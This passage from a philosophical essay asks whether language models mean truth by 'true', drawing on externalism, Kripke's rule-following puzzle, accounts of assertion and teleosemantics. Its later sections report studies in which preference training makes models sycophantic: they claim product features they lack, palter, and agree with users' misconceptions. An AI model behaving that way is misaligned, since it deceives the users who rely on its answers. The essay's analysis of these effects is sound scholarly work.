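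Perhaps "true" is more like "and". On one view of logical words, to mean *and* by a word is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from "A" together with "B", and to infer each of them from "A and B". The truth schema gives the corresponding rules for "true", which allow a speaker to infer "it is true that the gate was shut" from "the gate was shut", and vice versa. A model that follows such rules would mean truth by "true" because of how it uses the word, whatever the word's history. Text contains many examples of these inferences for a model to learn from, and Mandelkern and Linzen note that connections between words are exactly what language models are good at.

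Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that following the rules for "and", even perfectly, is enough for a model to mean "and". An electrical circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on has the same structure, but it doesn't mean anything. They argue that the rules give a word the meaning of "and" only if it joins sentences that already have a meaning. The same objection applies with even more force to "true". The rules for "it is true that" let us add or remove the phrase freely, and a wire that passes on whatever signal it receives has a similar structure. So the rules can't supply the whole meaning of the sentences in which "true" occurs.

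If externalism is right about ordinary words, "gate" and "shut" can get their meaning from the history of the training text, and the rules only need to supply the meaning of "true". This combination seems more promising than either part alone, but it makes the meaning of a model's "true" depend on whether the model follows the rules. Slocum and colleagues' model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems and also called the law false. If only the rules matter, it is unclear whether that model made a mistake about gravity or meant something slightly different by "false".

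### The speaker who calls popular claims true

Deference could settle such cases, since a person who defers to other speakers can misuse a word and still mean what they mean by it. Suppose Nora calls a statement true whenever she thinks most people believe it. She says it is true that people use only 10 per cent of their brains.

Nora may be using popularity as evidence of truth. If a neuroscientist convinces her that people use all of their brains, she says the popular claim wasn't true after all. She clearly uses "true" to mean true, but popularity is a poor way to find out what is true.

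Or she may think that "true" just means "popular". When a friend corrects her, she, like Burge's patient, accepts the correction, and she takes back what she said about brains. On Burge's account, she was talking about truth all along but had a mistaken theory of it.

Now suppose nothing changes her mind. She says, "It's true that we use 10 per cent of our brains, although actually we use all of them", and sees no conflict. When public opinion changes, she says the claim used to be true. She still got the word from English speakers, and she may even insist that she means what they mean, but it is much harder to believe that she is thinking about truth.

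Burge recognised that deference has limits. If someone uses "orangutan" for a fruit drink, we don't conclude that they believe they are drinking an ape. Speakers may reach the limit sooner with "true" than with "arthritis". A patient who wrongly thinks he has arthritis in his thigh still knows that arthritis is a painful disease that affects the fingers and wrists. If deflationists are right, there is little to know about truth besides the schema, so someone who rejects its plainest instances has hardly any understanding for deference to build on.

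Stone and Stojnić could still say that Nora is using the English word "true", selected and inherited in the usual way. Her sentence about brains would then be false even though she has popularity in mind. This seems right, and it shows that the meaning of her sentence depends on the language she is speaking, while whether she has the concept of truth depends on what she does with the word. The same goes for a model, so its output could contain a meaningful English sentence about truth even if the model lacks the concept.

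In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) argues that a historical chain alone is not enough to account for reference. We judge what other people are referring to by how they use words, draw distinctions, explain relations and accept corrections, and Rhee takes reference to consist in a profile of such practices. Rhee mainly discusses names, but the idea suits "true" quite well because the profile includes both inference and deference. However, it doesn't determine which should take priority when they conflict, as they do in Nora's case.

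### Error, drift and responsibility

Inheriting meanings from human speakers explains how a model can call something true and be wrong. If its words have their English meanings, a model trained on forged cookbooks makes a false claim about oven temperatures, whatever caused it to produce that claim. A model whose answers were shaped by credulous annotators doesn't mean "what my annotators approve of" by "true", any more than a child means "what my parents approve of". Without an outside standard like this, it would be hard to say what the model had got wrong.

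Inheritance doesn't make the model more likely to be right. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, but Luke is still wrong about who proved the theorem. A model could likewise inherit the meaning of "true" and still apply the word to popular myths most of the time.

It is also unclear how long an inherited meaning lasts. Koch discusses an objection from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who pointed out that a name can change its reference without anyone intending it to. "Madagascar" seems to have named part of the African mainland before Europeans misunderstood it and applied it to the island. Pretraining may tie a model's use of "true" to ordinary usage, but later training could weaken that tie. As long as the model's readers take "true" in the ordinary sense and object when the model misuses it, there is good reason to call the misuse an error rather than a new meaning. This judgment would be much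 less clear if models learned the word mainly from each other and nobody objected.

A false sentence also doesn't show that whatever produced it has broken Price's truth norm. A photocopier can reproduce a false sentence without being at fault. Luke, by contrast, owes his friend a correction once he finds out about Gödel. Whether a model could owe anyone a correction depends on whether it belongs to the community whose word it uses, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave that open.

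## Whether being corrected makes a model a participant

People usually correct speakers who misuse the word "true", which helps keep those speakers' use in line with everyone else's. People correct models too. Annotators mark down answers that repeat a myth, and users later object to answers they think are false. If this is the kind of correction that people give one another, a model might belong to the community whose word it uses. Otherwise, it may only have learned from the community's text. The idea that correction matters this much comes largely from a puzzle about what it takes to follow a rule.

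### Past use fits more than one rule

In 1982 Kripke published an influential reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out its central example. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic says the answer should be 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant "quaddition", an operation that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Every sum the person did before this fits both addition and quaddition.

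The sceptic asks what fact about the person determines that they meant addition rather than quaddition. The sceptic does not dispute the person's arithmetic or memory, and both sides agree that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. The fact would also have to show why the person ought to answer 125, since meaning something by a word makes some uses of it right and others wrong. Pointing to an instruction the person once learned, such as how to carry digits, raises the same problem, because the words of the instruction also have a finite history of use.

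Kripke rejects the reply that the person was already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains why. First, people have dispositions only for numbers they can handle, so the sceptic can redefine quaddition to depart from addition above that point. Second, a person's dispositions determine what they will say, not what they should say. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong answers, and the answers are wrong because this person means addition.

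Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the puzzle to language models, treating the training data as the finite history of use. They report that models trained on sums up to a certain length were nearly perfect at those lengths but collapsed on longer ones, as they think the puzzle predicts. I don't think it does. A person who gets lost in a forty-digit sum still means addition, and a model that never failed would still fit some rule that departs from addition later on. The collapse shows what these models are disposed to do, but not which rule makes their answers wrong.

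### A rival to "true"

We can build the same puzzle for "true". A statement is *trup* (from "true" and "popular") if it appears in a model's training data and is true, or if it doesn't appear there and most people believe it. The two words apply to the same statements in the data. For example, the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains is in the data and false, so it is neither true nor trup. But if a rumour spreads after training ends that a certain bridge has closed, and most people believe it although the bridge is open, the rumour is trup but not true.

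If a model now outputs "it is true that the bridge has closed", it is wrong if its word "true" means *true* and right if it means *trup*. The training data fits both meanings, because *true* and *trup* match on that data by design.

The model's weights don't settle whether it means "true" or "trup" either. They determine how probable the model makes the word "true" after any prompt it can process, so researchers can map its dispositions much more thoroughly than a person's. They might test it on a thousand new rumours and find that it calls nearly all the popular ones true. They would then know how the model uses the word, but not whether it means "trup" and is applying it correctly or means "true" and is making mistakes.

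A deflationist might answer that the truth schema rules out "trup". The proposition that the bridge has closed is trup, yet the bridge hasn't closed, so nobody who accepts the schema for new claims can mean *trup*. This does rule out "trup", but the sceptic can invent another word that obeys the schema for every claim the speaker will ever consider and violates it for some others. An inclination to accept the schema is also a disposition, so the sceptic will ask what makes it correct to go on accepting it. The fact that truth is simpler than trupness doesn't help either, because simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what someone means only if there is already a fact about what they mean.

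The puzzle applies to people too. Everyone who speaks English learned it from a finite number of conversations, so we can't conclude from the puzzle alone that a model means less by "true" than a person does. If there is a difference, it lies in which solutions to the puzzle are available to each.

### Agreement with other speakers

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a speaker settles what they mean, and asks instead when other people may say that they mean something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we may say someone means green by "green" if we see them use the word as we do in enough cases. Similarly, if a teacher asks for 68 + 57, the teacher will say that a child who answers 125 has learned to add, and that a child who answers 5 needs more lessons.

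A model seems able to pass this test, since it applies "true" as people do in most cases. But Barman and colleagues argue that an ongoing practice of correction holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test faces only a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". They are right about benchmarks, but people also ask chatbots about new cases, such as a new bridge or a new rumour, and object when the answer is wrong. It is still unclear whether those objections hold the model to a rule.

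The main objection to relying on agreement is that a whole community can be wrong, as the doctors who blamed cholera on bad air were. If everyone believes a rumour that a bridge has closed, it may still be open. If agreement were enough to make the rumour true, the community's word "true" would mean something like "trup". The community's past use is also finite, so the sceptic can ask the same question about the whole community as about one speaker.

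Kripke's solution is about when we may say what somebody means, so it doesn't imply that the majority is right about bridges or sums. We still need to explain how a lone critic can be right when everyone else is wrong. I think the best explanation is that speakers share not only verdicts but also ways of disputing them, including the truth norm that Price describes, and the critic uses these to tell the others that they are mistaken. If that is how a community fixes the meaning of "true", then a member has to be able to take part in these disputes, and giving the same answers as everyone else isn't enough.

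### Keeping score

Brandom gives a detailed account of how such disputes work. Someone who asserts a claim takes on a commitment, and the other speakers keep track of it, much as players keep score in a game. They also track whether the speaker is entitled to the commitment, meaning whether the speaker has good enough grounds for it.

Suppose a witness says that a gate was shut. Each juror attributes that commitment to the witness, along with others that follow from it, such as that the dog didn't walk out through the gate. The commitment also rules out others, such as that the gate was open. A lawyer can challenge the witness to say how they know. If the witness was standing beside the gate, they keep their entitlement to the claim, and a juror who repeats it can refer any further challenge back to the witness. If the witness was at home that day, they lose that entitlement and ought to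 withdraw the claim.

Different jurors can keep different scores. A juror who has seen a photograph of the open gate will attribute to the witness a commitment that the juror rejects. Each juror can therefore distinguish what the others accept from what is so, without having to treat agreement as truth.

In *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, Shapiro (2018) contrasts Brandom's kind of account with an older one, associated with the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in which a speaker becomes liable if the claim turns out false. Shapiro finds Brandom's account more defensible; its norms concern how speakers challenge and defend claims. The difference matters here because training can impose something like a penalty on a model without anyone asking it for a reason.

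A model could stand in at least three relations to this practice, and arguments about models sometimes slide from one to another:

- The data can describe the practice. Training text contains countless challenges, defences and retractions, and the model learns to predict them.
- Training can correct the model. Annotators or automatic checks score its answers, and the scores change its weights.
- The model can be answerable in use. Somebody challenges a particular claim, and the model itself has to defend it, withdraw it, or face the consequences.

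Learning a practice, being corrected, and having to answer for what one says do not always occur together. Someone who reads court transcripts learns how lawyers challenge witnesses, though no lawyer challenges the reader. A trainer corrects a sniffer dog that signals at the wrong suitcase but does not ask it to justify the signal, whereas a witness has to answer for what they said.

Stone and Stojnić think a model's words can have their ordinary meanings without the model taking part in a community practice, so they require little more than the description in the data. Philosophers who start from Brandom's work usually require more.

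### Ratings as sanctions

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that correction in training does much to make a model a participant. They point out that a text-only model has contact with the world only through the training text, preference feedback and conversation that people give it. They conclude that truth for a chatbot can't be a match between its sentences and the world. On their reading, a chatbot that outputs "P is true" expresses a commitment to P within the conversation. When annotators prefer another answer, they treat this negative feedback as a sanction, through which people and the model together establish what is correct. Arai and Tsugawa therefore favour a consensus theory of truth for chatbots, on which a community of language users determines what is true. They extend this to training in which models rate each other with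 no human present.

The theory has trouble with mistakes that everyone shares. If the annotators all believed the myth about the brain and the model learned to agree, their consensus would make the myth true. Arai and Tsugawa could appeal to a wider community that includes neuroscientists, but then any misconception that community shared would count as true.

One of their own examples causes them difficulty. To show that models lack a secure link to the world, they imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored". The model would probably come to believe the new sentence, and they conclude that people can easily distort the truths that reach a model. But if consensus between the model and its trainers determined what was true, there would be no distortion. The change counts as distortion only if apples stay red whatever anyone tells the model.

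Brandom would not accept that sanctions settle what is correct. Arai and Tsugawa quote his insistence on a distinction between "what is done and what is correct or ought to be done". An annotator's rating is something done, and it can be wrong. They reply that participants in a practice follow a norm as a norm, while an observer can describe it as a set of dispositions. This may be a good account of how human norms fit into the natural world, but it covers models only if they have a participant's view of the practice, and receiving ratings doesn't show that they do. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models really use concepts in reasoning, as Brandom requires.

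A rating also differs from the corrections that people give each other. A lawyer who shows the witness a photograph gives the witness a reason to accept or dispute. A rating leads to small changes in a huge number of weights and contains no reason that the model could dispute. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that correcting a speaker means treating them as answerable for a commitment they have made, whereas training feedback only shapes statistics about which words follow which. The remark about statistics looks like the redescription fallacy again, but the point about commitment doesn't depend on it.

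The contrast with people is less sharp for small children. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) cites a finding that about half of the attempts to communicate by children aged 12 to 18 months led to some kind of repair. Nobody gives a one-year-old a reason for saying "dog" instead of "cat" and expects the child to weigh it. Yet adults already treat the child as trying to get the word right, and a few years later the child will ask why, or tell the adults that they are wrong. So a learner can join the practice after much correction without reasons, but the correction alone doesn't show that they have joined.

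### Whether anyone can hold a model to its word

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, also appeal to sanctions but reach a less favourable verdict. They hold that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function (roughly, they serve to say how things are) and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. Base models don't meet the first condition. Models fine-tuned for "correctness" or "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to their sources) may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn judge that nobody can sanction them in the required sense.

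On this view, correction in training can give a model's answers the function of describing the world, so that a false answer fails to perform it. Assertion also requires the model to be answerable to those it deals with. Sambrotta thinks these two conditions are too weak, because a system could meet both without responding to reasons. Arai and Tsugawa, by contrast, count negative feedback as a sanction, so whether correction makes a model a participant depends heavily on what counts as a sanction.

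Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, ties sanctions to being a person. People who assert things without good reason may annoy others, lose status or, in serious cases, lose their freedom. Schlangen argues that a supposed commitment isn't a commitment if breaking it can have no consequences. Consequences work on people because each person has reasons to care about what happens to them. A chatbot is not an individual of this kind. Its owners can restore it from a backup, and it isn't clear whether a sanction should apply to the model or to one running copy of it. Users can abandon a chatbot that gives bad answers, and developers can retrain it, but Schlangen thinks this gives accountability "only in aggregate". Someone who drove ten miles out of their way because a chatbot wrongly said the bridge had closed can't hold it accountable for that particular claim.

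In an earlier paper, Schlangen instead required participation in norms, which means treating them as reasons that people can offer, request and challenge. He distinguished this from conforming to norms, as a model does when it matches the examples it learned from. Someone who says "there is a tiger" on seeing a big hungry cat may be told that tigers look different. They can accept this, or they can ask "Says who?" and dispute the standard. A dispute of this kind reached the US Supreme Court in 1893, when it ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botany classifies them as fruit. Until such a dispute is settled, people who agree on all the facts about tomatoes can still disagree about whether it is true that a tomato is a vegetable.

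Schlangen argues that a sufficiently accurate model could avoid taking part in such disputes only if there were one correct set of norms to find in the data. Outside a few fields with authoritative definitions, there probably isn't one. Gardeners, for example, disagree about which plants are weeds.

In 2022 Schlangen suggested that a system would get closer to meaningful language if it kept a coherent set of norms, used them to explain itself and reacted to corrections. Chatbots now do a fair amount of this. According to the 2025 argument, participation also depends on speakers recognising each other as persons, which no improvement in explaining or revising answers would supply. This seems reasonable as a condition on assertion, since part of the point of an assertion is to give listeners somebody to hold responsible. It is much less clear that understanding "true" requires such recognition.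 A speaker whom nobody could punish, but who always withdrew a claim on seeing good evidence against it, would seem to know very well what was wrong with saying something false.

### The argument from respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, does connect standing in a conversation with understanding "true". A cooperative speaker, Almotahari argues, has "discursive respect" for the listener. This is a disposition to take the listener's goal in the conversation properly into account and to act accordingly, which usually means getting things right for them. In a joint activity, anyone who benefits from such respect ought to return it, or else they are free-riding. The argument goes as follows:

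1. If models could have discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them respect in return.
2. Users owe models nothing of the kind. Someone who walks off while another person is in mid-sentence owes an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes the tab while a chatbot is answering does not.
3. So models are incapable of discursive respect, and therefore of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge by giving one's word, as cooperative speakers do.
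5. So models can't make assertions.

Almotahari then uses Dummett's comparison between truth and winning. Someone who understands what it is for an English sentence to be true knows how to regulate their assertions so that they assert only truths. Almotahari holds that this takes discursive respect, which models lack, so they don't understand truth. On this account, models also don't belong to any linguistic community, because members can speak cooperatively with each other and models can't. If this is right, it undermines Mandelkern and Linzen's case that models' words refer, which depends on their belonging to such a community.

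The weak point is the inference from what users owe models. Almotahari suggests that users owe models no respect because models can't suffer the harm that disrespect does to people, such as making them feel small. But then the absence of harm is enough to explain why users owe them none. It doesn't show whether a model is disposed to get things right for the user, since a system that can't be hurt could still have that disposition. Almotahari answers that a disposition that creates no duty to reciprocate isn't respect in the relevant sense. That may be right, but then it is hard to see why understanding truth should require respect in that sense, when the disposition to get things right seems to be enough.

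Almotahari recognises that people can know how to do something they are currently unable to do, as a violinist with an injured hand still knows how to play a sonata. He replies that the violinist only needs an obstacle removed, whereas a model would need something it has never had, a kind of vulnerability that gives others duties towards it. But Almotahari also says that bullshitters know how truth ought to govern assertion and don't care. They understand truth perfectly well despite having no respect for their listeners. Unlike models, they may still be capable of respect, but the example gives little reason to think that their understanding consists in this capacity.

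### Degrees of participation

Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, rejects a simple yes-or-no answer and distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the capacity to track norms and adjust to them, from norm-responsibility, the capacity to recognise norms as binding on oneself and to answer for breaking them. Preference feedback makes models norm-sensitive. For example, a user asks a chatbot what Paris is known for, is told about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, and explains that they meant Paris, Texas. The chatbot apologises and describes the town in Texas. Leighton counts this as genuine participation because the exchange has done what such exchanges do between people.

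Whether a model can be responsible for its claims is a separate question. If a chatbot says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a user corrects it, it will probably agree that the capital is Canberra, but it might say Sydney again in the next conversation. Leighton takes this to show that it never really revised anything. This is weak evidence by itself, since a person with severe amnesia can sincerely take back a claim and repeat it the next day. Some systems also now keep a memory between conversations. Leighton replies that a system with a memory would still have to treat its earlier claims as commitments that limit what it may say later. Experiments can test part of this, but Leighton holds that even a perfect score would not amount to responsibility, which requires awareness of a claim as one's own.

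Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, holds that no experiment could settle whether being corrected makes a model a participant. When people talk to chatbots, only the people decide whether an output counts as correct, and only they bear the consequences of relying on it. Having a commitment means occupying a position among speakers who can challenge and sanction one another, which is not an ability that a test could detect. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

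Brandom does think of commitments as social statuses, but this creates a difficulty for Fenoglio. In a passage that Schlangen's 2025 talk quotes, Brandom traces these statuses to practices of "taking and treating" individuals as committed. Users often treat chatbots this way, as when they write "but you said earlier that the bridge was open". If enough people did so, chatbots would seem to acquire commitments even if nothing else about them changed. Fenoglio's best reply would be that users stop treating chatbots this way when a false answer costs them money, and instead complain to the company or blame themselves for believing it.

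### Who answers for a false answer

If people turn to the company, perhaps the company made the assertion. Butlin and Viebahn consider whether people use AI systems to make proxy assertions, much as a firm speaks through a press officer. This account fits a recorded station announcement well enough, but Sambrotta notes that in ordinary chatbot use it is hard to identify anyone on whose behalf the chatbot speaks. Nobody at the company has seen the answer about the bridge, and nobody there has to believe it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that commitments in speech hold between particular speakers. A refund from the company may therefore not satisfy a customer who wanted whoever told them about the bridge to retract the claim.

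The model's answer about the bridge is false even if nobody can retract it. The people who read it belong to a community that keeps correcting uses of "true". If that practice can answer Kripke's sceptic at all, it does so for the sentences they read as well as the ones they write. By their standard, "it is true that the bridge has closed" is wrong if the bridge is open, so they needn't wonder whether it might be correct in the sense of "trup". They can call the answer false without supposing that the model has broken a commitment.

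## What rewards teach a model to track

Readers can call a model's answer about the bridge false by the standard of their own language. Whether anything inside the model could also be mistaken is a separate question. Some philosophers think training makes this possible because it strengthens the internal states that help a model succeed. They think that what a state helped the model do can determine what it represents.

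### How a history of selection makes error possible

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that say a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to track. These theories offer a solution to the problem of the frog, whose brain state occurs with flies and sometimes with bees, based on the state's history. Frogs with this state caught flies, survived and passed it on, so its function is to occur when there is a fly, just as a heart's function is to pump blood. When a bee triggers the state, the frog misrepresents the bee as a fly.

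Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this idea to language models. They set two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world, whether or not anybody interprets it that way:

- The state carries information about the thing, through a chain of causes that may be long and indirect.
- Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

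They think models meet the first condition fairly easily. People who dealt with uranium wrote about it, and models learned from their writing. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, and learned about it from others.

The second condition is harder to meet, because developers train a base model to predict tokens, not to describe the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that predicting tokens may be only the immediate function of a model's states, and that a state could have a further function that it performs by predicting tokens. Their clearest case is preference feedback. If judges rank pairs of answers only by which one contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, training on these rankings makes accurate answers more probable and so strengthens the states that help to produce them. Those states then have the function of carrying information about the world, and they fail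 to perform it when they lead to a false answer. The model doesn't have to be very accurate, since a state can have a function and often fail at it.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that preference feedback is a fairly marginal procedure and that base models are already impressive without it, so it would be odd if feedback determined whether a model's words have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters, since some very simple organisms have states that represent things and a complicated system might have none.

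Their view has a stranger consequence, which they accept. Suppose one model goes through pretraining and post-training, while another goes through only pretraining and by chance ends up with exactly the same weights. The two models would answer every question alike. But the states that got their function from preference feedback in the first model would lack it in the second, so the same state could be a mistake in one and not in the other. Anyone who finds this incredible will want meaning to depend on what a model does now. However, as Kripke's puzzle showed, present dispositions don't determine which uses are errors, whereas a history of selection at least could.

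Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can sometimes be enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. The researchers could read from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent (Goldstein and Levinstein, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2026). Representing the board helps to predict the next move, so training for prediction plausibly selected internal states because they represent the board.

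But in Othello the board determines which moves are legal, whereas the facts about brains don't determine what people write about them. A model predicting what a popular magazine will print about brains does best by tracking what the magazine's writers believe. The argument from pretraining is therefore strongest where the text can't be false.

### Whether a model can borrow its connection with the world

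Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training is a kind of selection but asks what it selects for. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, so which frogs survive depends on where the flies are. A rater compares a model's answer with their own beliefs and expresses a preference, which reaches the model only as a number that makes similar text more or less likely. The model has adapted only to what satisfies the rater, who has dealt with the world. Cojocariu concludes that the model's history gets its connection with the world from the raters.

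To illustrate this, Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. The settlers soon use words like "heavy" and "outside" differently, because gravity is weaker there and going outside without a suit is fatal. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air, and will stop only when developers train it on text the settlers have written.

The example shows that the model's connection with Mars would be slow and would run through people, not that there would be no connection. If the settlers rated the model's answers, the Martian atmosphere would lead them to mark down the advice to step outside, so it would be part of the explanation of why the model changed. School pupils learn about uranium in a similar way, from teachers who mark what they write.

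Cojocariu would answer that pupils experience the world before they learn any words, and that words connect with things only through such experience, which text can't pass on. But if that is right, the details of training hardly matter, because no reward for text could give a model's states meaning, however accurate the raters were.

Even if we reject this view of experience, a smaller worry remains. If a model is connected to the world through its raters, it gets the same reward for stating a fact as for stating a falsehood that all the raters believe.

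### Truth or approval

The real raters were not much like the judges in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example. *Truth Machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Forty English-speaking workers compared sample answers to each prompt and chose the best. OpenAI told them to look for answers that were helpful and harmless as well as truthful. They disagreed a good deal, and Munn and colleagues suggest that tired workers may also take shortcuts.

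Disagreement among the raters shows that the signal depends on what they happened to believe. It doesn't by itself support Munn and colleagues' conclusion that the workers "have their own ideas of what constitutes truth", since two jurors who disagree about whether a gate was shut can mean exactly the same by "true".

Suppose a model has to answer a hundred yes-or-no questions. The raters all hold the same beliefs, which are right on 90 of the questions and wrong on 10, including the one about the brain. An answer they agree with earns one point, and any other answer earns nothing. Before preference training, the model gives the right answer to each question 70 per cent of the time.

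Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard idealisation of what happens next (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference feedback). Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose β is such that one point multiplies an answer's probability by 9. On a question that the raters get right, the chance of a right answer rises to

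0.7 × 9 / (0.7 × 9 + 0.3) ≈ 95 per cent.

On a question that they get wrong, the extra weight goes to the wrong answer, and the chance of a right one falls to

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 9) ≈ 21 per cent.

Doubling β raises the factor from 9 to 81, with these results:

| | Before training | Factor of 9 | Factor of 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the raters are right | 70% | 95% | 99% |
| Right answers where the raters are wrong | 70% | 21% | 3% |
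| Right answers overall | 70% | 88% | 90% |
| Answers the raters approve of | 66% | 94% | 99% |

Preference feedback can make a model much more accurate overall but less accurate on popular myths. A model that always told the truth would win approval only 90 per cent of the time, and further training would make it less truthful.

This happens because the raters share their errors. If each rater made independent mistakes on one question in ten, raters would prefer the right answer nine times out of ten on every question, and enough training would make the model more accurate than any single rater. The model must also be able to identify the exceptions. If it couldn't distinguish popular myths from other falsehoods, it would earn the most approval by always giving the true answer. To gain the last ten points of approval, it needs a state that carries information about what people believe. A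 base model surely has many such states, since it learned to predict what people write.

Truth explains the reward on 90 of the 100 questions, and the raters' approval explains it on all 100. If the function of a state in the model depends on what earned the rewards, its function is to mark what raters approve of, and it is working properly when it leads the model to endorse the brain myth. If its function depends on what the raters were trying to reward, its function is to mark truth, and the state has failed. Makers' aims often determine what an artefact is for. A badly calibrated thermometer, for example, still has the function of showing the temperature. But the training algorithm responds only to the raters' choices, and on ten questions they chose the falsehood.

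Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this problem by stipulating that their judges rank answers for truth alone. In a later blog post, they allow that a model's states may have "alien" contents, which track whatever matters for prediction or reward without matching any human concept. Approval could be one such content, or something narrower, such as sounding confident. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one with qualifications.

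If the model's words have their English meanings, a sentence endorsing the brain myth is false even if the state that produced it correctly represented what raters like to hear. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not crediting models with any conception of truth or falsity. A deflationist may need less than such a conception, since a model that represents the gate as shut and accepts the truth schema doesn't need another state whose function is to mark truth in general. But its state must represent the gate, rather than what raters would think about the gate.

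### What preference training does to a model's claims

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separated approval from truth. A model acted as a shopping assistant with a table of facts about three products, while the customer could see only the prices. The customer asked for a particular feature, such as support for 5G. The cheapest product had the feature in a third of the cases and lacked it in another third. In the remaining third, the table didn't include this information. Liang and colleagues tested two small Llama models before and after preference training aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction, and used another language model to classify the assistant's claims.

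Before this training, one of the models, Llama-3-8b, described the product as having the feature in 11.8 per cent of the cases where the product lacked it, compared with 67.9 per cent afterwards. When the table had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. These last claims weren't necessarily false, but the model had no grounds for them, so in Price's terms they broke the justification norm. Satisfaction rose, with more than 80 per cent of answers getting the top rating.

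The training also made the assistant palter more often, that is, mislead people with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning the risks. After training, paltering harmed customers' choices more than any other misleading habit that Liang and colleagues measured. An assistant could palter and still score well on a true-or-false quiz about its own sentences.

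The word "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, had already argued on conceptual grounds that the term fits language models, because the models are indifferent to the truth of their outputs. Liang and colleagues instead treat indifference as something that comes in degrees. They ask the model a multiple-choice question about the product, take the probability it gives to the answer as its belief p, and record whether it claims the feature to a customer (y = 1) or denies it (y = 0). Their Bullshit Index is

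BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means that the claims follow the beliefs closely, or systematically reverse them, as a consistent liar's would. An index near 1 means that claims and beliefs are unrelated. Preference training raised the index by 0.285, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model wasn't so much confused about the truth as no longer committed to reporting it.

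The index can also rise without any indifference, if a model becomes biased towards good news. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims that a product has the feature whenever its belief is above 0.5. Its index is about 0.13. If it starts making the claim whenever its belief is above 0.1, the index rises to about 0.48, although its beliefs still determine every claim.

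Before training, Llama-3-8b was over seven times as likely to claim the feature for a product that had it as for one that lacked it (87.5 against 11.8 per cent). Afterwards it was only 1.4 times as likely (97.8 against 67.9), so a customer could learn very little from the claim. But the customer could still rely on the trained model when it said that a product lacked the feature, because it said this about 25.8 per cent of the products that lacked it and only 1.2 per cent of those that had it. These figures suggest that training made the model too ready to claim the feature, but that its answers still depended partly on whether the product had it.

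This is also a reply to Hicks and colleagues. If indifference to truth simply followed from how language models work, the untrained Llama's claims wouldn't have depended so heavily on the facts in the table. Hicks and colleagues could fairly answer that a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, though a thermometer doesn't care about anything. But then their claim is about whether models care, and it can't explain why one of these models made much more reliable claims than the other, a difference that came from what developers had rewarded.

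The experiment has limits. It used small models, took its facts from the table, and trained the models to satisfy customers who couldn't check what the assistant told them. Developers who ask raters to look for truth and give them time to check should get better results.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem isn't confined to shops. Shapira and colleagues tested several publicly available reward models, the networks that learn to predict raters' preferences, on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the replies that agreed got the higher average score. They then had a model write many replies and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the one they kept agreed with the user more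 often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

Choosing by score therefore made the model more truthful when the reward favoured correcting the user and less truthful when it favoured agreeing. On most questions it favoured correction, even though Shapira and colleagues had designed the questions to tempt the model into agreeing. They suggest two possible reasons why the reward favoured agreement on others. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second effect is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions.

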